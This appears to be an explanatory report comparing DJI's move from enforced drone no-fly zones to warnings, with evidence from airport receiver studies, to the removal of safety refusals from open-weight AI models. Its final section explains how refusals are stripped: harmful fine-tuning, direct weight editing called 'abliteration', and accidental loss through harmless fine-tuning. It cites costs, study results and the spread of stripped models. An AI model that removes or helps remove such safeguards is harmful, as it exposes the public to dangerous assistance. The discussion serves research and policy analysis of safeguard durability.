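Some people suspected DJI of retaliating for that hostility. In *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, written for the American pilots' association AOPA, Moore pointed out that the announcement came ten days after a Commerce Department notice that prepared the way for a ban on DJI drones. The German technology site heise online said in *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* that it was unclear whether American import restrictions had made DJI less willing to help secure American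 airspace.

DJI denied that the American update was retaliation for a threatened ban. It said that politics does not drive its safety decisions, and that it had planned the update months earlier but held it back to make sure it worked properly. Outsiders can't check DJI's account of the delay, but the dates of its European updates are public evidence, and they strongly support the company. DJI began making the same change in Europe a year before the Commerce Department's notice, in countries that were not threatening to ban it. Retaliation would also have been a strange tactic, since it would have given DJI's opponents in Congress a new argument.

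A weaker version of the suspicion is still consistent with the European dates. A company that expects to lose a market has less reason to spend money on unlock requests there, or to put up with customer complaints to keep the government's goodwill. DJI may have planned the change for the reasons it gave, and the political situation may have left it little reason to reconsider, but no public evidence settles this.

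### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American announcement, Peter Akemann, a business executive, launched a drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to see the damage from the Palisades Fire. According to Courthouse News, he flew it about a mile and a half (2.4 km) towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Canadair CL-415, a plane from Quebec that scoops up sea water and drops it on fires, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025) reported that the damage grounded the plane for five days. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identified the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, one of the company's lightest models.

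Akemann pleaded guilty to one count of unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department said he had admitted flying recklessly. A federal judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and a month of home detention, according to Gizmodo's *L.A. Man Sentenced to 14 Days in Prison for Accidentally Crashing Drone*. AIN put his fines and restitution at more than $150,000.

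The switch to warnings can't have caused the collision on 9 January, because DJI was still enforcing its American zones that day. News reports often discussed the collision and DJI's announcement together because they came within a week of each other. The collision also doesn't prove that enforced zones were useless, because it is uncertain whether this drone ever encountered one.

The authorities said the drone was in closed airspace, but Moore wrote that the plane's path that day appeared to have stayed clear of the temporary restrictions around the fires, in which case DJI's map would not have blocked the flight. However, he dated the collision to 8 January, a day before the date given in the court case, so he may have compared the wrong flight path or the wrong restrictions. The authorities' account is probably more accurate.

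If the airspace was closed, the closure may have been too recent to be on the drone's map when it took off. Gizmodo reported that the restrictions had just come into force when the collision happened. Akemann faced no charge of tampering with the drone.

Even an up-to-date geofence could not have removed all the danger, because it protects a fixed area and the plane was flying back and forth between the ocean and the fire. The FAA noted that interfering with firefighting is illegal whether or not it has closed the airspace. Akemann had also lost sight of his drone, which a geofence doesn't detect. An up-to-date hard limit might have stopped him at the edge of the closed area, where he could have ignored a warning. But a collision just outside the boundary would have been equally possible under either system.

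The case does weaken DJI's argument that Remote ID now served the purpose of the no-fly zones. Engadget noted that such a light drone may not have been broadcasting its identity, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by "investigative means". The collision left investigators with wreckage to examine, but they would have had much less evidence if the drone had narrowly missed the plane and flown home.

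### Official maps in Europe

In Europe, DJI no longer decides where the zones are. Since January 2026, its class-labelled drones have relied only on the zones that national aviation authorities publish, according to an announcement reported in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. A class label shows that the maker has declared the drone to meet the EU's technical requirements for its category. DJI removed its older zone data so that pilots would not confuse it with the authorities' maps. European regulators call the remaining function geo-awareness. The drone's software gives the pilot current information about restrictions, and the pilot is responsible for complying.

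Official data doesn't depend on the brand of drone, so a pilot who buys from another company should find the same zones. Using it also means that accountable public authorities decide what to protect. But sites that DJI had chosen to protect and no authority has zoned will have disappeared from the map, and a country that is slow to publish a new zone can no longer rely on DJI's version.

The EU still requires makers to build a height limit into drones that carry a class label. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), drones in the lightest class must be limited to 120 m above the take-off point. In the next three classes, the maker may instead let the pilot choose the maximum height. The class-label rules don't cover privately built drones.

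According to the preamble to the same regulation, a business that modifies a drone in a way that may affect its compliance should count as the manufacturer and take on a manufacturer's duties. A company that sold height-limit removal in the EU, as the Russian firm did elsewhere in 2017, would therefore be responsible for the whole aircraft. The provision applies to businesses, not to an owner who modifies a drone at home.

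Geofencing may return to Europe as public policy. After drones disrupted several airports and flew over power plants, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) promised in February to assess the technical conditions for geofencing that could keep "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas. It also proposed requiring registration and identification for all drones above 100 grams, and possibly extending geo-awareness to the same weight. A 100-gram threshold would cover drones like the one in Los Angeles. Unmanned Airspace reported that the Commission intended to propose new drone rules by the third quarter of 2026.

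The Commission expects geofencing to help only with compliant drones and accidental entry, much the same purpose DJI gave for its own system in 2013. The Commission's plan also lists hostile states, terrorists and organised criminals among the people behind drone incidents, but for those threats it relies on detection and counter-drone equipment, which don't depend on the drone being compliant.

### American proposals

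The United States has moved towards more no-fly areas without requiring drones to enforce them. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let places such as refineries and amusement parks request restrictions on drones overhead, and Congress later added railways and state prisons. The FAA (2026) proposed a rule for this in May. It estimated that the rule would cost $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites obtained a restriction.

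Each restriction would be a legal designation. It would not physically block drones or authorize the site to set up a geofence or interfere with a drone. The FAA expects the restrictions to help mainly by keeping law-abiding pilots away. Police and guards could then concentrate on the remaining drones, since fewer of them would be there for innocent reasons. If DJI's apps keep using FAA data, they will probably show warnings for these areas.

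A hard limit would also be awkward to apply under the proposal, because several categories of operator could still cross a standard restricted area if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. A drone can use satellite positioning to detect that it is above a refinery, but that doesn't show whether its pilot has notified the refinery. To enforce the rule without blocking lawful flights, the drone would need a record of each notification, and pilots would again have to wait for an unlock.

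At least one member of Congress has tried to make geofencing compulsory. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Self, 2025), proposed in August 2025, would require every drone made by DJI to include technology that keeps it away from military bases, at a distance set by the Secretary of Defense. DJI would no longer be able to decide whether to keep the limit around bases. Unlike Schumer's bill ten years earlier, the amendment named a single manufacturer, so it would not affect pilots who bought another brand. It also did not address owners who remove the technology.

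### Who can change the drones already sold

DJI alone decided to introduce its no-fly zones, tighten them and then give them up. A manufacturer can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants, however hard the limit is for an owner to remove. In 2017, DJI used software updates to restore limits that owners had removed. In 2025, it used an update to lift the limits for everybody, though some owners had never asked for this and people on the ground might have objected. The change took effect the day DJI announced it, whereas the FAA's proposal would give the public at least 30 days to comment on most new restrictions.

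DJI could bring the zones back with another update, but its ability to update drones in the United States now depends partly on the government. In December 2025 the FCC, the American communications regulator, added foreign-made drones to a list of equipment barred from new approvals. Under FCC rules, this would also have stopped many software and firmware updates for models approved earlier. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) allows updates that reduce harm to American consumers, such as security patches, until at least 1 January 2029. The FCC has since proposed taking some approved DJI models off the market, but *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reported that this would not affect drones people already own.

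The waiver doesn't mention geofencing, so DJI would have to argue that restoring a no-fly zone reduces harm to consumers, even though most of the benefit would go to other people. If the waiver expired without a replacement, DJI could also lose the right to fix the firmware bugs that owners exploit to remove the remaining limits.

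## What difference did enforced no-fly zones make?

When DJI replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings, its former head of policy said the old system had clearly made flying safer, while the company said Europe had managed without it, but neither published figures. The best public evidence comes from radio receivers that researchers set up near airports to record where people flew drones. Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University led most of this work, and all of his data come from the years when DJI still enforced its zones there.

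### Nineteen days in Tampa

In February and March 2018, Wallace and colleagues kept a DJI AeroScope receiver on a commercial building in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days. It only receives signals, so it did not affect how anyone flew. They discarded 62 of its 320 detections, mostly for lacking a location, and compared the remaining 258, from 77 drones, with DJI's map.

| Class of zone | Detections inside it | Share of all 258 |
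|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 | 0% |
| Authorization | 2 | under 1% |
| Enhanced warning | 129 | 50% |
| Warning | 227 | 88% |

The zones overlap, so the figures add up to more than 258.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing deterred flights only where it restricted them as well as warning the pilot. Their counts suggest that the type of restriction also mattered. Enhanced warning zones restricted a flight until the pilot dismissed a message, yet half of the detections were inside them. Detections almost disappeared in authorization zones, where the pilot needed a verified DJI account. Requiring a verified account may therefore have stopped many people, while a message that anyone could dismiss seems to have stopped few. This difference matters because DJI moved its American restricted zones into the enhanced warning class in 2025.

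However, the comparison does not account for how large each kind of zone was or how many people wanted to fly there. The enhanced warning zones around two Tampa airports were large enough to overlap. Most pilots flew near houses or businesses, and few people have reason to fly over a runway, so a restricted zone there might be nearly empty even if DJI did not enforce it.

The study did not estimate what share of flights would have entered a restricted zone without any limits. If the share were 2 percent, for example, the chance that 258 independent flights would all miss these zones would be 0.98²⁵⁸, or about 0.5 percent, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that the zones worked. But the detections came from only 77 drones, and many owners probably fly from the same few places each time. Counting each drone once raises the chance to 0.98⁷⁷, or about 21 percent, so a count of zero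 would not be surprising.

The researchers also thought that pilots who flew on after a warning had shown poor judgment, but some of them probably had a good reason to continue. More than 60 detections were within 3 miles of Peter O. Knight Airport, which lies in uncontrolled airspace, where commercial drone pilots generally don't need FAA authorization. The study also doesn't show what share of pilots ignored the warnings, because the researchers didn't count pilots who read a warning and decided not to fly.

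Wallace and colleagues counted 93 potential violations of FAA rules: 42 for flying outside daylight hours, 47 for flying above 400 feet (122 m) and 4 for flying in the controlled airspace around Tampa International Airport. Some flights were counted more than once, since at least three of the four in controlled airspace were also above 400 feet. Some pilots may have had waivers. Only the four airspace violations depended on the drone's location, so even perfect no-fly zones would not have prevented most of the others.

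Some of the most worrying flights were in places where DJI did not block drones. On the approach to Peter O. Knight Airport, where a landing plane would be about 387 feet up, the receiver detected drones 17 times between 300 and 400 feet, within the FAA's usual height limit. Three heliports in downtown Tampa had only small warning zones, which were not always centred on the landing pads.

### Daytona Beach and the FAA's map

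Two months later, the researchers spent 13 days recording drones from a building beside Daytona Beach International Airport. According to AINonline's *Study* (2018), they tracked 192 flights by 73 drones. Werfelman (2018) reported that nearly 97 percent of the flights were within 5 miles of an airport. The receiver was next to an airport and had a range of only about 10 miles, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds.

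*Assessing Small UAS Operator Flight Behavior and Potential Interference with Aviation Operations* (Wallace, Haritos and Robbins, 2018) compared the flights with the FAA's facility maps, which divide the airspace around an airport into segments and show how high the FAA will let drones fly in each without further safety analysis. It found that 93 percent of the flights were inside the mapped area and 21.5 percent were above the height for their segment. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Drones Pose Increasing Risks to Aircraft, Study Confirms* quotes the researchers' conclusion that more than one in five flights presented "an unmitigated risk" to nearby aircraft. The measurement supports only the weaker conclusion that these flights needed further safety analysis, since a flight above the mapped height is dangerous only if an aircraft might come that way.

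These percentages are also based on the FAA's map rather than DJI's zones, so they don't show how many pilots got past a block. The researchers' proposal to build a geofence unlock code into every LAANC approval is more relevant to the later dispute. DJI did not discuss this alternative when it defended its change in 2025, although the proposal had been public for more than six years.

### Close encounters at Dallas-Fort Worth

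A much longer record comes from Dallas-Fort Worth, then the third-busiest airport in the world. An AeroScope on the roof of an airport hotel recorded 459,549 flights by 28,995 DJI drones from August 2018 to July 2021, according to *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023). *Ensuring Air Safety Amid Proliferation Of Drones* gives a figure of more than 481,000 flights, from a 2024 study of largely the same data.

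The researchers compared the drones' positions with those that aircraft broadcast, and looked for cases in which a drone and an aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) of each other, one of the FAA's criteria for a near midair collision. They found 24, or about one for every 19,000 drone flights. Eleven involved airliners, seven helicopters and six private planes.

Ten of the 11 encounters with airliners happened on the paths into and out of Dallas-Fort Worth, all in places where DJI's flight restrictions were active. The enforced zones did not keep these drones away from the airliners, either because DJI had reviewed and approved the pilots' requests to unlock them or because the pilots had bypassed the limit. The researchers could not tell which.

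Eight of the ten encounters involved the same drone, a DJI Mavic 2 that flew along the approach to one runway in 2020 and came close to eight airliners in 84 minutes. The ten encounters therefore involved at most three drones, out of nearly 29,000 within range. More drones may have entered the restricted zones, since the researchers reported only those that came near an aircraft.

General Aviation News reported that the researchers wanted the FAA's no-drone areas to extend 3.5 miles past the ends of the riskiest runways, instead of about 1 mile. This would make more flights illegal, but a longer zone in DJI's software probably would not have prevented the ten encounters. Two were already inside the FAA's area, and DJI's block already covered the other eight.

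The helicopter encounters had a different cause. All seven happened within 1.25 nautical miles (2.3 km) of a heliport, and DJI gave most heliports only a warning zone with a radius of 500 m. If the drone pilots were standing near the encounters, they would have received a warning in only two cases. Wallace and colleagues suggested larger warning zones, because heliports are easy to miss among city buildings.

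The distances are approximate because the software compared positions in ten-second intervals, and an airliner landing at 140 knots covers about 2,400 feet in that time. The yearly totals are also hard to interpret. The researchers found two encounters in 2018, one in 2019, 14 in 2020 and seven in 2021, but two drones caused 11 of the 14 in 2020. The FAA did not require aircraft in this airspace to broadcast their positions until January 2020, so the counts for 2018 and 2019 probably missed some encounters.

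Counts of flights inside no-fly zones can also miss drones whose owners have removed the limits, because modified firmware such as "1001" can both remove the zones and hide the drone from the people counting.

### Flights that never happened

A receiver can pick up a drone that is switched on but never takes off. But the researchers did not report how many pilots switched on a drone near a runway, found that it would not start, and drove home. Pilots who saw the zone on a map and stayed at home sent no signal at all. If *A* pilots try to enter a zone and the limit stops a share *b* of them, the number who get in is

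entries = *A* × (1 − *b*)

Researchers need to count attempts as well as entries to tell a useless limit from an excellent one. Ten entries into a no-fly zone could mean that ten pilots tried and the limit stopped none of them, or that 1,000 tried and it stopped 99 percent.

The closest published measure of the zones' effect comes from DJI, which processed more than 1 million requests in a year to lift the geofencing temporarily, according to The Watch. DJI's Adam Welsh said the number had become hard to handle. The zones evidently got in the way very often, but many of the pilots who asked had permission to fly, and one pilot could have sent dozens of requests. The figure also leaves out everyone who gave up, went somewhere else or removed the limit. DJI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many requests it refused, and why.

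### A height limit that left a trace

Height limits are easier to study than no-fly zones. A drone that reaches its maximum height stays in the air, where a receiver can still record it, so if the limit works, flights should cluster just below that height.

Such a cluster appears in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by ASSURE, an alliance of universities that researches drones for the agency. Wallace's team placed seven Remote ID receivers at four sites in Indiana and one in Daytona Beach, and collected data from November 2023 to November 2024. DJI made 86 percent of the drones whose serial numbers they recorded.

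The height data cover 6,037 flights. Between 8 and 16 flights peaked in each 50-foot band from 1,100 to 1,600 feet. In the next band, which includes DJI's limit of 1,640 feet (500 m), 51 flights peaked. Only one flight went higher. If about 10 flights would have peaked in that band anyway, the limit probably stopped around 40 from climbing further. This is better evidence that a limit changed pilots' behavior than any of the counts of drones in no-fly zones, because it shows pilots reaching the limit.

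The one flight above the band may have been made by a modified drone, or it may be a measurement error, since the Remote ID rules allow the reported height to be off by 150 feet. Other modified drones may be missing from the data. ASSURE notes that software for removing the height limit is available online, and owners who use it may also have stopped their drones from broadcasting.

Pilots kept to the FAA's usual limit of 400 feet, which DJI's 500 m limit does not enforce, far less consistently. Of the 6,037 flights, 573 peaked between 400 and 500 feet and at least 781 reached 500 feet or more, together about 22 percent. Some of these may have been legal, for instance because the pilot had a waiver or was flying close to a tall building. The legal limit still seems to have influenced many pilots, since 1,441 flights peaked between 350 and 400 feet, compared with 410 in the next 50 feet.

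A take-off block may not work as well as a height limit. A pilot whose drone won't start has more reason to look for a way round the limit than one who has already reached 1,640 feet, which usually gives him most of the view he wanted.

### What the Remote ID study can say about 2025

ASSURE published its report in March 2025, two months after DJI's change in the United States, but the data in it end before the change. The researchers wrote that the change's effect was unknown, but predicted more flights over airports, prisons, military bases and other protected places.

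They based this prediction on the large number of DJI drones in use and on evidence that some pilots were already flying where they shouldn't. In Terre Haute, for example, a drone took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and a county jail. In July 2024 the receivers in Indianapolis picked up two drones during a temporary closure for a VIP visit. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police but were less sure about the other. The FAA had issued the final notice less than two and a half hours before the closure began, so the drones' stored maps may not have included it.

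These flights are weak support for the prediction because they happened while DJI was still enforcing its zones. They suggest that the zones had gaps, but they can't show how many more pilots would enter without a block. The prediction is still reasonable, since making entry easier for everyone is unlikely to reduce it, but the effect could be large or almost zero.

Remote ID receivers also miss many drones. Two-thirds of the signals in the study came from within a mile of a receiver. By April 2025, operators had listed Remote ID equipment for only about half of commercial drone registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones. A follow-up study, which ASSURE planned to begin in late 2024, could provide data from after the change. But if more drones are broadcasting by then, receivers will detect more flights in protected areas even if pilots behave as before.

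The two sets of data from Daytona Beach show that a comparison over time can easily mislead. In 2018, 21.5 percent of the flights there exceeded the heights on the FAA's map, compared with 48 percent (161 of 335 flights) in ASSURE's data from 2024. DJI was enforcing its zones in both years, so their removal can't explain the increase. The two sets came from different receivers, and in 2024 a drone regularly surveyed the construction of an Amazon warehouse beside the airfield, probably with the FAA's approval. If the second set had come from 2025, the increase might have looked like a result of DJI's removal of the zones.

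### Why sighting reports can't settle it

The FAA also collects reports of drones from airline crews, police and others. These more than doubled while DJI was enforcing its zones, from 1,210 in 2015 to 2,595 in 2021. The number of drones was growing too, so the increase doesn't show that the zones failed. A fairer measure would be reports per flight, but no national system counts flights.

Many reports are also wrong or impossible to check. In August 2021 news agencies reported that an airliner had hit a drone after leaving Chicago, but the FAA later said it had probably hit a Mylar balloon. The agency has called the reports unreliable because it can't verify that the object was a drone or that the flight broke any rules. Analysts who reviewed large sets of reports classed from 3 to 35 percent as near misses, partly because they defined the term differently. A set of 50 reports from NASA's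 confidential reporting system for aviation includes one from an airline first officer who had passed what was "possibly a UAS" (a drone), and several from drone pilots about their own unauthorized flights.

Crews also miss many drones, because small ones are very hard to see from a moving aircraft. At three of ASSURE's airports, people had filed only 28 reports in about ten years, and their locations did not match where the receivers found the most drone traffic.

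January 2025 is an especially bad dividing line for such data. Americans had reported thousands of supposed drones in the last weeks of 2024, and the publicity may have made flight crews more likely to report them too. A drop in reports during 2025 could just mean that the scare had ended. People also fly drones more in summer, so a fair comparison would use the same months of different years and leave out the weeks of the scare.

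### Testing the claim about Europe

How much Welsh's statement that Europe had seen "no evidence of increased risk" shows depends on how likely anyone was to notice an increase. The Dallas data allow a rough estimate. At most three drones caused all ten airliner encounters inside DJI's restrictions there in just under three years, or about one drone a year. If such pilots turn up at random at that rate, the chance of a year without any is e⁻¹, about 37 percent. If the rate doubled, the chance would be e⁻², about 14 percent. A year without any such pilots at a single large airport is therefore only weak evidence that the risk has not doubled.

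Data from many airports would be much more informative. For 20 airports like Dallas-Fort Worth, the same calculation gives about 20 such drones a year before the change and 40 afterward if the number doubled. That increase would be hard to miss if somebody had installed receivers and matched the drones with air traffic. DJI did not say whether its statement relied on such measurements or on an absence of reported accidents, which would be weak evidence.

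DJI switched European countries to warnings in stages, which allows a better test. For most of 2024, some countries had lost the enforced zones while their neighbours still had them. Researchers could compare how much drone entries near airports changed in the two groups, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If entries rose by 30 percent in the countries that had switched and by 20 percent in the others, the growing number of drones could account for the 20 percent rise common to both groups. The other 10 percentage points would be an estimate of the switch's effect.

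The estimate would be reliable only if the countries had similar trends before the switch and counted drones in the same way throughout. It would understate the effect if many pilots had not yet installed the new map, because their drones would still have blocked flights. The comparison works only for 2024, since DJI planned to switch the remaining EU countries in January 2025.

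## How is safety behavior removed from an open-weight model, and what does it cost?

The maker of an open-weight model trains it to refuse by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them further to remove that behavior. They don't need to find a mistake in the software, whereas hackers usually had to find one in DJI's software to remove a drone's no-fly zones.

A model refuses certain requests because training made refusal the most likely response, and more training towards a different goal can make refusal unlikely again.

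### The maker's problem and the owner's

Both the maker and the owner are solving an optimization problem. Let *w* be the complete set of weights, *U*(*w*) the usefulness of the model with those weights, and *R*(*w*) the share of harmful requests it refuses. In simplified form, the maker looks for the weights that give the highest value of

*U*(*w*) + *λR*(*w*)

where *λ* is how much the maker values refusals compared with usefulness. Call the weights that the maker releases *w*₀. An owner who wants the refusals gone starts from *w*₀ and looks for weights that

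minimize *R*(*w*), while keeping *U*(*w*) ≥ *U*(*w*₀) − *ε*

where *ε* is the loss of usefulness the owner will accept.

The owner has a much easier problem than the maker, who started from random numbers and had to build up every ability the model has. The owner starts with a useful model and only has to avoid spoiling it. There are an enormous number of ways to change billions of weights slightly, and the owner needs just one that lowers *R* and leaves *U* almost the same. This is impossible only if every change that lowers *R* also substantially lowers *U*, which is what researchers trying to make refusals last hope to achieve.

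The difference in computation is just as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. The number of weights is the same for maker and owner, so the difference depends only on the amount of text. If the maker trained on 10 trillion words and the owner trains on 200,000, counting repeats, the owner uses about one fifty-millionth of the maker's computation.

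### Two deliberate methods

An owner can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. The model already learned subjects such as chemistry and programming in its original training, so the examples only have to change how it responds to harmful requests. A small number of examples can be enough.

The other method is to edit the weights directly, without further training. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers. In many models, a particular pattern in these numbers is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak when it isn't. The person editing the weights changes them so that the model can no longer produce this pattern. Practitioners call this "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

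Both methods are a few years old. *Guardrails Under Test* recounts that in 2023 researchers removed the safety training of a commercial model with ten examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning, and that others spent less than $200 to cut the refusals of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1 percent. In 2024 a team led by Andy Arditi showed that a single pattern controlled refusals in 13 chat models. Direct editing has since become the more common method, and software now automates it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it (WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026)). It can take a few minutes. Models too large to run on a laptop need more expensive hardware.

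### Accidental loss

Owners can also remove refusals by accident. When a business fine-tunes a model for its own purposes, the training usually doesn't reward it for continuing to refuse. In the notation above, the owner maximizes a new version of *U* and leaves out *R*, so *R* can drift.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove much of a model's safety behavior. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that complied with almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples, after which the models complied with as many as 85.7 percent. A model that was good at science questions lost only about 10 percent of its accuracy on them after a similar amount of harmless training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics problems also weakened safety behavior substantially, though less than training on harmful answers did.

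Researchers disagree about why models lose refusals so much more easily than knowledge. One popular explanation is that a few unusual examples in the harmless training set shift the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three did comparable damage, so conflicting examples may be enough to cause the loss but aren't necessary, and an owner can't rely on screening them out to prevent it.

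Guo and colleagues argue instead that safety training mostly teaches the model how to route a request it already recognizes as harmful. To test this, they tracked the signals for refusing and complying through the layers of a model that no longer refused. The refusal signal still grew stronger in the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. They also measured how sensitive the model's responses were to small changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, harmless fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive, but answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive.

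If this account is right, the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them, so its refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues restored them with a few safety examples. They also halved harmful compliance without changing the weights, by starting the model's answer with a fixed phrase typical of a refusal.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, that it depends on a small fraction of the weights, and that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards what it learned in its much larger original training. Each of these would make refusals easier to lose than knowledge, and more than one could be true.

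Accidental loss of safety behavior matters because the owner may not notice it. A company that fine-tunes a model for legal drafting will probably test it on contracts, not on requests about weapons. If the company then publishes the model or sells access to it, other people get a model with weakened refusals. The company can repair the model at little expense, but only if it checks for the loss.

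### Before and after removal

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate and accidental removal of safety behavior on the same models. They used Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and others on 50 or 1,000 harmless answers. They also edited most of the models directly.

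They then tested compliance by asking 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and having another AI model judge whether each answer complied. They tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related science and computing, which models rarely refuse because the questions are harmless in themselves. They tested general quality with 100 trivia questions. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3.

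| Weights | Complied as released | After direct editing | After harmful fine-tuning | After 50 harmless examples | Knowledge before / after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 67% | 58% | 34% | 57% / 57% |
| 3 billion | 3% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 66% / 67% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 98% | 73% | 74% | 73% / 73% |
| 70 billion | 18% | 99% | 78% | 77% | 82% / 82% |
| 405 billion | 3% | not done | 80% | 60% | 85% / 85% |

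The knowledge scores hardly changed, so safety training had left the models' biology knowledge intact. It had only stopped the models from including that knowledge in their output, and removing the refusals gave the owner access to all of it.

The results for harmless examples are surprising because many of the 50 answers were polite refusals of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model still went from complying with none of the biology questions to 74 percent, and to 86 percent after 1,000 examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, but including refusals in a training set evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

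Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied knowledge by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. They call the difference in this score before and after removal the safety gap. For the 8-billion-parameter model, harmful fine-tuning raised the score from zero to 0.73 × 0.73, a gap of about 0.53. The gaps for all five model sizes are 0.32, 0.45, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.65.

The gap therefore generally grows with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues concluded, but it dips at 70 billion parameters. The unaltered model of that size already complied with 18 percent of the questions, so there were fewer refusals to remove.

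A small gap may only mean that a model refused few requests before removal. As released, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights complied with 75 percent of the biology questions. Direct editing raised this to 92 percent, and the gap was about 0.10. The 72-billion version went from 21 to 98 percent, with a gap of about 0.65. More than half of the difference between these gaps comes from the larger model's better refusals before removal. The score after removal matters more to the public than the gap, and in both families it was much higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

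The score is a rough measure. Each multiple-choice question has four answers, so a model that answered every question at random would still score about 0.25. Choosing the right answer about a virus is also much easier than giving somebody workable instructions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be too high for this reason. The comparison before and after removal is more reliable than the score, because both tests used the same questions.

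### What the owner loses

Fine-tuning made the models worse in a way that the knowledge test did not detect. After harmful fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the trivia questions fell from 93 to 70 percent, while the 405-billion-parameter model's fell from 97 to 92 percent. Larger models generally lost less, which is unfortunate because they also have the most dangerous knowledge.

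Direct editing caused almost no loss in performance on this test. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 92 percent afterward, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 98 percent, one point higher than before. In terms of the owner's problem, *R* fell almost to zero while *U* barely changed.

Removal didn't always work. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't find a suitable edit for the smallest Qwen model. That model refused little to begin with, so harmful fine-tuning mostly damaged it. The training reduced its knowledge and lowered its compliance on the biology questions from 74 percent to 51 percent.

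Trivia questions can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, with directly edited versions of each. All four predicted whether the shares of each of 60 Polish companies would rise or fall in the coming week. The predictions covered 18 weeks, and each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 across the four. Short-term share price movements are almost as hard to predict as a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model would show a change in its inclinations rather than its skill.

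The edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. The originals had never refused the task, so the edits had changed something other than refusals. Stated confidence in the predictions fell slightly in the edited Google model but rose in the edited Alibaba model. The same person edited both models, so someone else's edits might have different side effects.

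An owner who only wants answers to questions the original model would refuse may not care about any of this. It matters more to a business that uses a stripped model to make decisions, since the model's advice could be more optimistic without the business knowing it.

### Have newer models become harder to strip?

The models in Dombrowski and colleagues' study are old by the standards of late 2026, but safeguards can be removed from newer ones too. In August, the University of Waterloo announced in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) that its researchers and FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the 2025 study, had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one. Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five newer models with their predecessors and found that removal had not become uniformly harder.

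Large models are harder to alter mainly because of the hardware they need. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could not alter the 405-billion-parameter model on their server, which had eight data-centre chips. They wrote a separate version of the software for a compressed copy of the model, and fine-tuned that copy on a server of the same size.

Makers could measure how well their safeguards resist removal by trying to remove them before a release. OpenAI has done a version of this, but *Guardrails Under Test* identified no major open-weight release whose maker had published a test of how well its refusals resist removal. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had removed their models' safeguards before testing how dangerous the models were. Tests of a model with its safeguards intact can mislead. The 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models looked about equally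 safe as released, but after harmful fine-tuning, the larger one scored about twice as high for giving dangerous help.

### How common stripped models are

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to make one. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). WYSU reported over 6,000 directly edited models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts used different tags, so the difference between May and July may not be growth, but the tenfold increase since 2024 is too large to be explained by a difference in tags.

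These figures are counts of uploads, not people. One model can appear many times in different formats, and some uploads may have hardly any users. But the counts leave out models without an obvious tag, including any that lost their refusals by accident.

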